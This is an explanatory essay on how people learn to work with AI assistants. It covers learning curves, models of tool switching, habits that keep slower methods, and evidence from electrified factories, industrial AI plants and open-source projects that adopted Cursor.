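# Learning to work with AI assistants: practice, delegation and the time before gains appear

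## What the claim is and how a learning curve works

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language by writing text or computer code. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Programmers took up these assistants early and use them heavily, which is why much of the careful measurement concerns programming. Many programmers say that getting good work out of an assistant is a skill that takes weeks or months to acquire, and that a first trial is too soon to judge the tools. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, describes a period of inefficiency, then one of adequacy, then one of discovery.

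In this loose form, the claim is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can tell anyone who reports poor results to practise more. Splitting it into four assertions, each of which could be false while the others are true, makes it testable.

One claim is that skill in getting good work out of AI (tool skill) differs from skill in the work itself, such as programming without AI (underlying skill). If so, two equally good programmers will get different results from the same model, and a weaker programmer will sometimes get better results than a stronger one. If people ranked the same with AI as without it, there would be little reason to treat tool skill as separate.

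Another part of the claim is that skill with AI tools grows with practice. People could differ in this skill without having learned it through use, perhaps because some write clearer instructions than others. Evidence of learning would be the same person doing better on comparable tasks, with the same model, after doing more of them.

People's first tasks with AI should take longer than the same tasks done in their usual way. A 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, did find that experienced open-source programmers were slower with AI than without it. But a useless tool would slow people down too, so we can't tell from a slow start alone whether gains will follow.

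The claim that many people stop before the gains arrive is the hardest to check. It is easy to count the people who stop, but nobody observes whether they would have gained by continuing. The people who persist may be those whom AI suited from the start. That would be a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who entered them rather than from the thing under study.

### One task, three ways of using AI

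How much a person has to learn depends on how much of the work they hand over. Suppose a choir's treasurer keeps the members' fees in a spreadsheet, with one row per member showing a due date and the payments so far. She can program a little, and she wants a program that lists everyone more than 30 days overdue and how much each owes.

With autocomplete, the AI proposes the next words or lines while the person keeps doing the task. Here she writes the program herself. She types the first line of a function, the model proposes the next four, and she accepts them, edits them or keeps typing. She specifies very little in words because the model works from the code she has already written. She checks only a few lines at a time, for example whether they read 04/03 as 4 March or April 3 and whether they count from the due date or the last payment, and a bad suggestion wastes only seconds.

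In a chat window she describes the whole program instead. The model has no access to her spreadsheet, so she has to describe everything the answer depends on, including the column names, the order of day and month, and what to do about a member who has paid half. The model returns forty lines at once. She copies them into a file and runs it, and if it fails she pastes the error message into the chat and tries the next version. Reading forty lines she did not write takes a while, so she may do better to test the program on three members whose balances she knows.

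An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by reading files, running programs and using other tools. She gives it the folder and states the goal. The agent opens the spreadsheet, finds the column names, writes the program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the fault. She no longer has to describe the file or copy messages back and forth. But she now also has to tell the agent not to change the spreadsheet, how to handle rows with no due date, and how to recognise when the job is finished. For example, the list for March should contain the eleven names she worked out by hand. Afterwards she checks the result against those names and looks at which files have changed. The main risk is a mistake that produces no error message, such as leaving out every member whose due date was blank.

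The need for delegation judgement, the ability to tell which tasks to give to AI, how to specify them and how closely to check the result, grows along this path. Someone who moves to an agent but still inspects each line as it appears pays for the agent and saves little time, while someone who inspects nothing misses the blank dates. Underlying skill still helps, because a person who has had trouble with date formats before will think to ask about them. That overlap makes the two skills hard to separate in data, even if they are distinct.

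### The power law of practice

A learning curve shows how the speed or quality of someone's work on a task changes as they repeat it in a given way. Formal study of these curves began in 1899, when the psychologists Bryan and Harter published their work on people learning to send and receive Morse code. The economists Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) recount in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* that after ten months the operators were four or five times as productive as in their first month. In other activities, the gains range from a few per cent to the tenfold increases of teams that assembled airframes.

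The best-known formula for the curve is the power law of practice:

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

T(1) is the time the first attempt takes, T(n) is the time the nth attempt takes, and b is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of the number of attempts multiplies the time per attempt by 2^(−b). Going from the first attempt to the second therefore cuts the time by the same percentage as going from the 50th to the 100th, which is why progress seems to stall after a fast start. The psychologist G. S. Snoddy proposed the law in the 1920s from work on learning movements. E. R. F. W. Crossman used it in a 1959 study of cigar rolling, and in 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom helped popularise explanations of why practice should follow it.

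This invented example applies the law to someone who changes methods. A job always takes 60 minutes by the familiar method. A new method takes 100 minutes on the first attempt, and the time falls by 20% each time the number of attempts doubles, which makes b about 0.32.

| Task | Minutes with the new method | Total minutes lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
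| 4 | 64.0 | 74.2 |
| 5 | 59.6 | 73.8 |
| 8 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| 12 | 44.9 | 2.7 |
| 13 | 43.8 | none (13.5 gained) |

The new method is first faster on the fifth task, by only seconds, and the user doesn't recover the time lost on the early tasks until the thirteenth. Someone who tries it three times has spent 250 minutes on work that used to take 180. No task has gone faster than before, so they will reject the method.

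The familiar method is a local optimum here, because any small or brief change makes things worse, although a larger change would eventually be better. A person who tries the new method for twelve tasks or fewer loses time overall. How long a trial must last to save time depends heavily on the speed of learning, which nobody knows beforehand. If each doubling of practice saved 10% instead of 20%, the new method would become faster only at the 29th task and make up the lost time only at the 81st.

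A person who gives up after three attempts is not necessarily making a mistake. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and D. J. K. Mewhort argued that the power law is partly a product of averaging. They found that an exponential fits individual people's curves better, and that the average of many exponentials looks like a power law. On an exponential curve, each attempt removes a fixed share of the remaining improvement, and the time settles towards a floor. If a method starts at 100 minutes, has a floor of 60 and halves its distance from that floor with every attempt, its times run 100, 80, 70, 65, 62.5 and so on. To the nearest minute, the first three match those in the table, but this method never beats the familiar one, and a person who keeps using it loses close to 80 minutes for good. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from three attempts, especially since real tasks vary in difficulty,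 so advice to keep going has to rest on evidence from people who have already gone further.

### Why instructions do not replace practice

If the best way of using a tool exists, somebody could presumably write it down. Jovanovic and Nyarko's model gives a reason why that helps only in part. In its simplest version a worker has to choose a setting z before seeing the ideal setting y for the job in hand. Efficiency is

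q = A[1 − (y − z)²]

where A is the most that anyone could achieve. The ideal setting varies from job to job around an average θ, so that y = θ + w, with w as random noise. The worker does not know θ, and each finished job provides one noisy reading of it. After τ jobs the expected efficiency is A(1 − x − σ_w²). Here σ_w² is the variance of the noise, and x is the worker's remaining uncertainty about θ:

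x = σ_w²σ_θ² / (σ_w² + τσ_θ²)

The uncertainty starts at σ_θ² and shrinks with every job, quickly at first and then slowly, but the noise stays the same however long the worker practises. A manual can explain some features of a technology, but others depend on the workplace and materials, and the worker has to infer those from cases. For the choir's treasurer, z might be the amount of detail in a request. General advice would tell her roughly how much to include, and she would have to learn the rest by working on her own spreadsheet.

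Most work involves many such choices at once. Jovanovic and Nyarko model this by multiplying the efficiencies of the separate choices, so one bad choice reduces the value of all the good ones. Learning is then slower, and the curve can even steepen for a while before it flattens, because the first lessons bring little benefit while the learner is still making other mistakes. When they fitted the model to data on twelve learning processes, including surgery, the activities with the largest total gains also tended to take longest to learn and to produce the widest differences between learners. If working with agents resembles those activities, we should expect a discouraging start and large gaps between equally experienced users, though this is an argument by analogy from data that predate the tools.

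They caution that much of what looks like learning by doing is the result of costly investment at the outset, such as training staff or getting new equipment to run properly. A programmer who spends a weekend writing standing instructions and automatic tests for an agent will probably work faster from then on, mostly because of that preparation rather than repetition.

### Practising on a tool that keeps changing

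The formula and the worked example both assume that the method stays the same while the person practises. But AI models change, which is the main difficulty in measuring whether people get better at using them.

METR tracks the models' progress by their time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that on METR's largely software tasks this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty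 in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Someone who does the job in the worked example once a week reaches the thirteenth task twelve weeks after the first. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows by about 70% in that time. If the job now takes 44 minutes instead of 100, the person may have learned a great deal, the model may have improved, or both. The growth in the horizon can't be used to work out how much each contributed. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work, so a horizon twice as long does not halve the time an ordinary job takes.

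People also change which tasks they delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. But according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the figures do not isolate the models' capability. They do not isolate the researchers' skill either. Researchers who learn which tasks an agent can manage, and give it only those, will see its success rate rise even if the model does not improve. The rate may also fall while both the researchers and the model improve, if the researchers start assigning harder tasks.

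To separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models, a study has to hold one of them fixed. It can compare new and experienced users of the same model in the same month. This rules out improvements in the model, but a selection effect remains because the experienced users are the ones who kept using it. A study can also keep one model unchanged and follow the same people through a series of similar tasks, though that model will soon be out of date. A randomised controlled trial, which assigns people or tasks to a treatment by chance, removes the selection effect only if it randomises who gets the practice. A trial that only allows or forbids AI on each task measures the effect of having the tool at whatever level of skill its users already have.

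## Why skilled users keep slower methods: word processors and a model of switching tools

When word processors replaced typewriters, office workers had to choose between a familiar method and a more capable one. John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, who studied computer users at IBM, observed in their 1987 chapter *Paradox of the Active User* that new users had great trouble learning the machines, and that those who got past the trouble tended to stop improving while they were still mediocre. Some of the software was badly designed, but Carroll and Rosson argued that better design would not remove the problem, because part of it came from habits that serve people well elsewhere.

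### Production bias and assimilation bias

People use a word processor to produce something, such as a letter, and they want it right away. Carroll and Rosson called this the production bias. It gives people a reason to use the machine and real work to practise on. But time spent reading the manual doesn't get the letter written, so new users skip it, and experienced users who already have a way of doing a job rarely look for a quicker one. Sarkar (2023), in *Should Computers Be Easy To Use?*, describes the active user in the title of Carroll and Rosson's chapter as someone who gets stuck because they prefer tinkering to reading documentation.

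Carroll and Rosson noted that many experienced users of a programmable text editor did not use macros, which are short programs that run a series of editing commands with one keystroke. These users kept entering the commands by hand.

People who never write a macro haven't necessarily lost time. Suppose a macro takes half an hour to write and saves 20 seconds per use. It takes 90 uses to recover the time spent writing it. Someone who needs it twenty times a day gets there within a week, but someone who needs it twice a week waits most of a year, and the document format may have changed by then. A count of people who never wrote a macro doesn't separate these two cases.

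The other habit is the assimilation bias, which is the tendency to interpret a new tool as a version of one they know. A typist who treats a word processor as an electric typewriter understands what the letter keys do, but she also expects the space bar to move her along a line without changing it, and is surprised when it inserts blanks and pushes her text aside. She will notice that mistake, but she is less likely to notice that one command could change a client's name throughout a contract, because typewriters had no such command and she has no reason to look for one. A programmer used to autocomplete could make the same error with an agent by asking it for four lines at a time.

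Carroll and Rosson discussed three ways of countering the production bias. One is for designers to make learning rewarding in itself, as computer games do. This helps people who have time to play, but a secretary with a letter due at five o'clock does not have that time, and exploring for fun may teach her functions her job never requires.

Designers can also help users learn while they work, with short instructions for real tasks or a suggestion that appears when a better command exists. The software then has to infer what the user is trying to do, and a wrong inference adds another interruption. Users who learn only what their current task requires may never discover a function that would have changed how they work.

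A harsher remedy is to require users to learn before they can continue their work. In 1984 Carroll and Carrithers proposed a related device, a "training wheels" interface that blocked complex features until the user reached a certain level. According to Sarkar, they doubted that it could be a permanent solution. Blocking features protects beginners from confusing errors, but it also delays anyone who needs a blocked feature immediately, and it doesn't help experienced users who can already use every menu and have a method that works.

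### Habits that survive years of experience

People can keep using less efficient methods even after they gain experience. Wai-Tat Fu and Wayne Gray, two cognitive scientists, examined this in 2004 with three sets of data on people using interactive software. For each set, they first checked that the procedure people preferred was less efficient than the recommended one. Gray and Veksler (2005), in *The Acquisition and Asymmetric Transfer of Interactive Routines*, report that the users of one system had practised for 20 and 40 hours and that the experience with another went back two years. One user was an expert architect who had moved from paper to computer-aided design and still drew in the order of steps he had used with a pencil. Fu and Gray called the pattern stable suboptimal performance.

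The inefficient procedures were well practised and general enough to work in many situations. They also consisted of small actions that each changed something on the screen, so users could see what to do next and had less to plan. Fu and Gray concluded that people seldom decide once and for all which procedure to use. Instead, they repeatedly choose the easiest next action, and those choices add up to a slow method. Veksler, Gray and Schoelles likewise say that people tend to pick routines that save milliseconds at each step, which can worsen performance on the whole task.

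If this is right, telling people that another method is faster may achieve little, because they aren't comparing whole methods. Fu and Gray had no AI tools to study, but their account implies that people would come to favour autocomplete over an agent, even for jobs where the agent is quicker. Autocomplete gives visible feedback every few seconds and needs almost no planning, whereas an agent's user has to write out a goal and then wait.

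Practice strengthens the drift because every use of the old method makes it faster, so a better method can be slower at first than one people have used for years. Gray, Lindstedt and colleagues, in *The Essence of Interaction in Boundedly Complex, Dynamic Task Environments*, give the example of people who type with two fingers while looking at the keys. They go back to it mainly because they are slow while learning to touch type. Studies of people who learned to use menus before faster, script-based methods found similar interference.

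The students in Gray and Veksler's own experiment did switch methods, but only in one direction. The 32 students programmed a simulated DVD recorder, setting the hour, the tens of minutes and the minutes separately for each show's start and end times. The start time settings were in one row and the end time settings in another. Half the students had to press a button above a column before they could change anything in it, and they came to work by column, setting the start hour and then the end hour. The others worked mostly by row, finishing one time before starting the next. After four shows, half of each group moved to the other version of the recorder.

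Students who now saw the column buttons for the first time stopped working by row almost at once. Those who had lost the column buttons kept working by column through all four remaining shows, although they no longer had to.

That persistence does not seem to have slowed them down. Their times did not differ statistically from those of students who had never had column buttons, although with eight students in each group the experiment could have missed a small difference. Students dropped the row-by-row routine when column buttons immediately made it slower, but they saw no reason to change when removing the buttons made nothing worse. An AI assistant resembles the second situation, since its arrival does not make programming by hand any slower than before.

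When people try a new method, an early drop in performance is a poor guide to how well they will eventually do with it. Gray and colleagues describe nine people who played the video game *Space Fortress* for 31 hours each. The group's average rose smoothly, but every individual's scores had plateaus, dips and leaps. Around the 71st game, one player found that he could prevent enemy mines from appearing by destroying the fortress fast enough. His score fell, because destroying mines earned points, and he rejected the idea. Between games 137 and 160, his score swung widely again while he worked out a different technique. He kept this one, which the researchers had not known was possible even though they had programmed that version of the game.

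Gray took part in most of this research, though not in the studies of typing and menus, so the findings are not fully independent. They still make it credible that competent people can keep a slower method for years. But the researchers could identify the slower method because they knew the better one, and a person deciding whether to take up a new tool usually doesn't know which method is better.

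### A model of the decision to switch

Jovanovic and Nyarko extended their learning model to a user who can move between tools. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1994), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing*, set out the full version, and the journal *Econometrica* published a shorter one two years later. As in their model of a single tool, the user tries to match an ideal setting that varies from job to job, and improves by learning its average. Here the tools form a ladder, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A user who stays on tool n can expect to produce

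γ^n(1 − x − s)

and one who moves up to the next tool can expect

γ^(n+1)(1 − αx − e − s)

γ is greater than 1 and measures how much better each tool is than the last for someone who understands both equally well. The user's remaining uncertainty about the current tool is x, which is zero for a complete expert. The noise s never goes away. On moving up, a share α of the old uncertainty carries over, and the new tool adds uncertainty e of its own. There is no fee for switching and no time set aside for training. The whole cost is that the user understands the new tool less well.

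Let γ be 1.3, α 0.5, s 0.05 and e 0.25, and measure output so that γ^n for the current tool equals 1. An expert who stays produces 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Switching would yield 1.3 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.05) = 0.91 in the first period, so an expert who considers only that period stays. A novice with x = 0.3 produces only 0.65 with the old tool and would produce 1.3 × (1 − 0.15 − 0.25 − 0.05) = 0.715 with the new one, so the novice switches.

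Both then learn, and one period of use reduces an uncertainty of x to sx/(s + x). An expert who had switched would begin with an uncertainty of 0.25 about the new tool and have 0.042 left after one period, which would give an output of about 1.18.

| Expected output | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who stays | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Expert who switches | 0.910 | 1.181 | 1.205 | 1.235 |
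| Novice who stays | 0.650 | 0.907 | 0.927 | 0.950 |
| Novice who switches | 0.715 | 1.177 | 1.204 | 1.235 |

By the second period, the novice who switched produces about 24% more than the expert who stayed, which Jovanovic and Nyarko call overtaking. The new tool looks unattractive to the expert because they are so skilled with the old one, and in the first period the old tool is better for them.

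With these numbers, short-sighted users switch if their uncertainty about the old tool is above about 0.114 and stay if it is below. The novice starts well above this threshold, but a single period on the old tool would reduce the novice's uncertainty to 0.043, and the novice would then reject the new tool. Two equally able people could end up on different tools because one of them started work a little earlier.

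Comparing users with non-users can therefore be misleading. In a survey taken in the first period, people with the new tool would produce 25% less than those without it, even though switching raised the output of everyone who switched. The gap is a selection effect, because the people who switched were the ones who were worst at the old tool.

In other cases, the expert switches and the novice doesn't. Jovanovic and Nyarko show that existing skill makes switching less attractive when α × γ is below 1, as in the example, and more attractive when it is above 1. If α is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the expert switches and makes 0.975, while the novice, who would fall from 0.65 to 0.624 by switching, keeps the old method. Whether the best programmers should be the last or the first to take up agents thus depends partly on how much of their underlying skill still helps when an agent writes the code. That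 has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the model.

### What patience changes

The main result of the published version, *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996), is that less skilled users can overtake skilled ones. A skilled user may never switch tools again, while a less skilled one keeps switching and becoming more productive. This result applies to short-sighted users, who compare only what the two tools would yield in the current period.

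The numbers above produce a milder form of it. After one switch, the novice understands the new tool so well that switching again would reduce output from 1.18 to 1.15, so a short-sighted user stops there. If γ rises from 1.3 to 1.35, however, the novice never stops switching. The complete expert still keeps the current tool, because switching would reduce output in one period from 0.95 to 0.945, or by about half a per cent. As a result, the expert's output never changes, while the novice's grows without limit.

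Short-sighted users' expected output also never dips, because they switch only when the new tool is immediately at least as good as their current one, and otherwise they get better at the tool they have. In this model, only users who look ahead knowingly accept a slower start.

The 1994 working paper also studies users who care about the future. If they give the future only a little weight, they mostly behave like short-sighted users, and overtaking can still happen. If they give it enough weight, and if someone who switched in every period would still produce a positive output, the best policy is to switch every time, however skilled they are. Their output may fall at first. Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, studied the same problem and proved that overtaking disappears among sufficiently patient users, because the skilled ones no longer keep the old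 tool. They also showed that a user who gives the future any weight is willing to switch at every skill level where a short-sighted user would, and usually at others too.

The expert in the example needs little patience for switching to be worthwhile. Switching loses the expert 0.04 in the first period and gains them about 0.23 in the second. Even someone who ignored everything after the second period should switch if they gave the second period more than about 17% of the weight of the first. If a period is a week or a month, hardly anyone is that impatient. So impatience is a poor explanation when real experts decline a tool that others find much better. They may never have compared the two methods as wholes, as Fu and Gray's work suggests, or they may doubt that the tool is better.

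### When the new tool may be worse, or keeps changing

In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, the user is unsure how to operate the new tool but knows γ, and therefore knows that the tool is better. The model's results depend heavily on this assumption, which fits AI assistants badly because a user can't tell from a few poor attempts whether practice will ever make a tool worth using.

Suppose the expert thinks the new tool is equally likely to have a γ of 1.3 or 0.9. With the worse value, a complete master would produce only 0.855. Expected output in the first period is now 0.77, so a trial reduces output by 0.18 instead of 0.04. If one period of use reveals the true value, and the expert can return to the old tool with no loss of skill, the trial still makes up for the lost output after two further periods on average. If learning the value takes five periods, or if the chance that the new tool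 is better is only one in ten, the trial looks much worse. The user in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model does not face this uncertainty and never has reason to return to the old tool.

Doubt of this kind may be why people seem to demand so much of a new tool. *Designing Interaction, not Interfaces*, an essay about why new ways of operating computers spread slowly, argues that users will switch only if they see immediate benefits that dramatically outweigh the effort of learning. Its example is the move to graphical screens, which Macintosh users made some ten years before most PC users. The essay does not measure what those who switched later lost by waiting.

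The model also assumes that each tool stays the same while people learn it. Sarkar describes how this stopped being true of ordinary software. When programs came on disks and changed once a year at most, users who studied the manual could count on using what they learned for a long time. Web applications and subscriptions brought constant updates, which made it hard to predict whether a feature would still look or behave the same after someone had learned it. With AI models, the quality of the tool's work changes as well as its interface.

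How constant change affects the decision to switch depends on whether the updates improve the tool. Suppose the expert switches, and in every later period an update halves the remaining uncertainty but adds 0.25 of new uncertainty, without improving the tool. Output settles at about 0.88 and never reaches 1.18, so staying with the old method, at 0.95, is the better choice however long the expert is willing to wait. Now suppose each update also makes the tool 30% better. Output goes from 0.91 to 1.15 to 1.49 and keeps rising, even though the user never fully learns the tool. METR's finding that AI models can handle increasingly long tasks makes the second case more plausible for AI, but better performance on test tasks needn't bring a 30% gain in anyone's own work.

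Improvement also gives people a reason to wait. The example lets the expert move up only one tool at a time. If the expert could skip a tool, the one two steps ahead would bring 0.97 in its first period, slightly more than the old one, so even a short-sighted expert would take it. The working paper has a version with skipping, but it assumes that uncertainty grows fast enough to rule out very large leaps, and these numbers don't meet that assumption. Someone who skips this year's assistant and adopts next year's might avoid the slow start, if what people learn on the first turns out to be of little use on the second.

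Other people's experience can also be a reason to wait. Karp and Lee point out that a firm that delays can learn from a larger number of firms already using the new technology, but that one that falls too far behind may be less able to learn from the leaders. Someone who starts late with AI assistants can copy the standing instructions and checks that early users worked out by trial and error. If judgement about delegation comes mostly from a person's own experience, as the argument about manuals suggested, there is less to copy and less to gain by waiting.

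Experts are sometimes right to keep the old method. If they have only a few jobs of that kind left to do, they won't have time for the gains to make up for the slow start. If the deadline is tomorrow, they may miss it working at the new tool's initial output of 0.91 but meet it at the old method's 0.95, and the later rise to 1.18 comes too late to help. Keeping the old method is also reasonable when the evidence for the new tool comes from people doing different work, or when the tool changes so often that its users never get past the slow first period.

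Experts are wrong to stay with an old tool when they have plenty of similar work ahead and good evidence that the new tool suits it, but still judge the new tool by their first few attempts. Never comparing the two methods is also a mistake, and probably a more common one. The architect who drew on a computer had already paid for the new tool and learned to operate it, but he still drew in the order he had learned on paper. He had used that order for so long that he may no longer have seen it as a choice.

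## How output changes after adoption: American factories and open-source projects

Many American manufacturers who bought electric motors around 1900 used them to turn the same overhead shafts that steam engines had turned, in buildings designed for steam. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared these motors with computers, which had spread through offices without an obvious rise in productivity. He argued that electricity had taken about forty years to transform manufacturing, so computers might need more time too.

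People now make the same argument about AI, that a poor first year is no reason to give up if output usually falls before it rises. But output could also rise first and fall later, in which case people would be too optimistic if they judged by early results. Factories and software projects provide an example of each pattern.

### Why electric motors took decades to pay off

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places the change to motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. For much of that time, factories used group drive, in which each motor turned a section of shaft that powered several machines. Owners could add motors this way without moving anything.

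The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. One department could stop to rearrange its machines while the rest of the plant kept running.

A factory owner usually needed a new building to get the full benefit of electric power. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay largely to this need, since replacing plants that still worked was unprofitable. Power companies' prices also didn't fall substantially until about 1914 to 1917.

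Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output relative to labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly wages relative to prices were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer while they rebuilt their plants.

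This history is good evidence that a major technology can take decades to pay off, but poor evidence that people start slowly and improve with practice. Productivity grew slowly before 1919 but did not fall, and owners were waiting for old buildings to wear out and for power to get cheaper, not for their workers to improve. An owner who kept a sound steam-powered plant until 1920 may well have been right to do so. Programmers have no buildings to replace, so if AI pays off late for them, the reason must be different.

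### How an investment can look like a loss

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson introduced the term "productivity J-curve" for a fall in measured productivity after adoption, followed by a rise above the starting level. They argue that this happens because the usual figures leave out part of what a firm produces while it adapts.

Suppose twenty people in a workshop make 1,000 chairs a month. The workshop buys a new machine, and for a year two of the twenty train the others and reorganise the work instead of making chairs. Output falls to 900 chairs a month. Measured in chairs per worker, productivity has fallen by 10%. But the two people are also producing skills and routines that will last for years. If these are worth 100 chairs a month, the workshop is as productive as before.

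After that year, all twenty make chairs again and produce 1,150 a month. The measured improvement is now too large, because part of the increase is the return on a year's work that nobody recorded as an investment. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found a J-curve for investments such as software and research among US-listed companies.

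The workshop could also lose output in a way that does nothing to raise it later. The new machine might cut seats faster than the old sanding bench can finish them, so half-finished chairs pile up and orders go out late.

### What American factories lost with AI

McElheran and colleagues looked for the J-curve in individual plants and firms, using data they collected with the US Census Bureau. They used a mandatory survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021, which plant managers usually filled in. They also used records of about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, and of those firms' growth up to 2021.

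The AI in these factories was mostly software that recognises images or makes predictions, for example to find faulty products, plan maintenance or forecast sales. About 23% of plants used any AI in 2021. The surveys predate the generative AI tools that appeared from late 2022, so they are evidence about organisations rebuilding their production, not about people learning to instruct an assistant.

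Plants with more AI produce more, but they are also larger, and the advantage disappears among plants of similar size in the same industry. When McElheran and colleagues also account for equipment, other software and management, plants with more AI are slightly less productive. The researchers used three comparisons to estimate how much of this difference AI causes. The table gives the change in productivity for a difference of one standard deviation in AI use, a measure of how much plants typically differ.

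| Comparison | Change in productivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with more and less AI in 2021, after adjustments | −1.3% | The plants may differ in ways nobody recorded |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about −2% | Other things changed in those firms too |
| Plants whose managers did and did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier | −44% | The managers' answers may reflect more than AI use |

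The first two estimates are close, and the most obvious selection effect would make them too small, because well-run firms are more likely to adopt new technology. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, the same team (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity does not predict whether it uses AI. This is evidence against the opposite bias, which would arise if struggling plants had turned to AI as a last resort.

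The 44% comes from a method that requires a factor that affects AI use but has no other connection with productivity. McElheran and colleagues used managers' answers about expertise. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of expertise used slightly more AI, by about 0.08 of a standard deviation, and their output was about 6% lower. The researchers attributed the whole 6% to that small difference in AI use, then scaled it up about twelvefold to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. With equipment taken into account, the estimated loss is 44%.

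Any other difference between the two groups of plants is also multiplied by twelve. Only 12% of managers named a lack of expertise, so the comparison group includes the 43% who named cost, and those plants may differ from the rest in many ways. McElheran and colleagues checked for this by looking at firms with a single plant and at workshops that make small custom orders. In both groups, the managers' answers don't predict AI use, and they don't predict productivity either. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that other differences affect the result for the remaining plants.

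Even if the method works, the 44% estimate applies only to plants that adopted AI because expertise was no obstacle, about 3% of the total. The estimate also changed between versions of the paper. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, which summarises an earlier version, reports a loss of around 60 percentage points. All three comparisons point to an initial loss, but one or two per cent is a much safer figure for ordinary adopters than 44%.

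### Why older plants lost most

Plants at least 25 years old account for most of the loss. The comparison based on managers' answers shows a 68% fall in productivity at these plants and no clear loss at younger ones. The same firms' records from 2012 and 2017, which don't depend on those answers, show a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. The estimates imply that firms older than about 13 years lost productivity when they adopted AI, while younger ones gained. Firms that were trying to enter new markets also lost less.

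McElheran and colleagues attribute the difference to the routines that older plants have built up. They cite research on a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used these notes to improve production. In their own data, older plants that adopted AI cut back on such practices. Fewer front-line workers reviewed the plant's performance figures or knew its production targets.

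They estimated the effect of this by multiplying the decline in such practices by earlier estimates of how much the practices raise productivity, one of which comes from an experiment in Indian factories. By this calculation, the lost practices explain about half of the old plants' losses. That estimate is rough, since the share was nearly one-third in the earlier version that MIT Sloan described.

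In the switching model, too, skilled users of an old tool have the most to lose. Their loss in the model is unavoidable because they know the new tool less well. But at least some of the old plants' losses may have been avoidable, since a factory can adopt image recognition and still tell its workers the production target.

### Whether the losses were real, and what came later

McElheran and colleagues found signs that production ran less smoothly after plants adopted AI, which would not be expected if the plants' losses were only unrecorded investment. Adopters held more half-finished goods, which suggests that they needed reserves against delays between steps. The increase is notable because many American factories try hard to keep these stocks low. Adopters also bought more industrial robots and employed fewer workers. McElheran and colleagues concluded from these changes, and from the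 abandoned management practices, that the losses came mainly from disruption and not from mismeasurement.

The evidence shows that disruption happened, but not that it caused most of the loss. Profits also fell, for instance, but they would fall too if a firm were paying for training that it expected to benefit from later. The direction of the estimates for stocks, robots and workers is more reliable than their size, because these estimates also depend on managers' answers about expertise.

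Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by about 0.8% more, sales by 0.5% more and sales per worker by 0.3% more. This is the upward part of the J-curve. In the comparison of 2012 and 2017, the same difference in AI use was associated with 2.6% lower sales. The two calculations aren't identical, but taken at face value, the extra growth had made up less than a fifth of the lost sales by 2021.

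McElheran and colleagues say they can't tell when the returns become positive overall. Their growth figures include only firms that survived until 2021, and they expect this to make the results look too good. A firm that failed after a costly AI project would drop out of the data. The study therefore gives good evidence of an early loss and weaker evidence of a recovery, and it does not show that the average adopter had a net gain.

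### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Software projects can adopt AI without rebuilding anything. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can edit many files at once, takes a programmer only minutes to start using. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. Such projects publish their code and a dated record of every change. Cursor users can add a file of standing instructions for the AI, and He, Miller and colleagues dated adoption from when that file appeared.

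They matched these projects with 1,380 others that never added such a file but had the same main programming language and similar activity over the previous six months. Then they compared the changes in the two groups. If an adopting project goes from 1,000 to 1,500 new lines a month while similar projects go from 1,000 to 1,200, the estimated effect of Cursor is 300 lines a month. This method assumes that both groups would have developed alike without Cursor, as they had before adoption.

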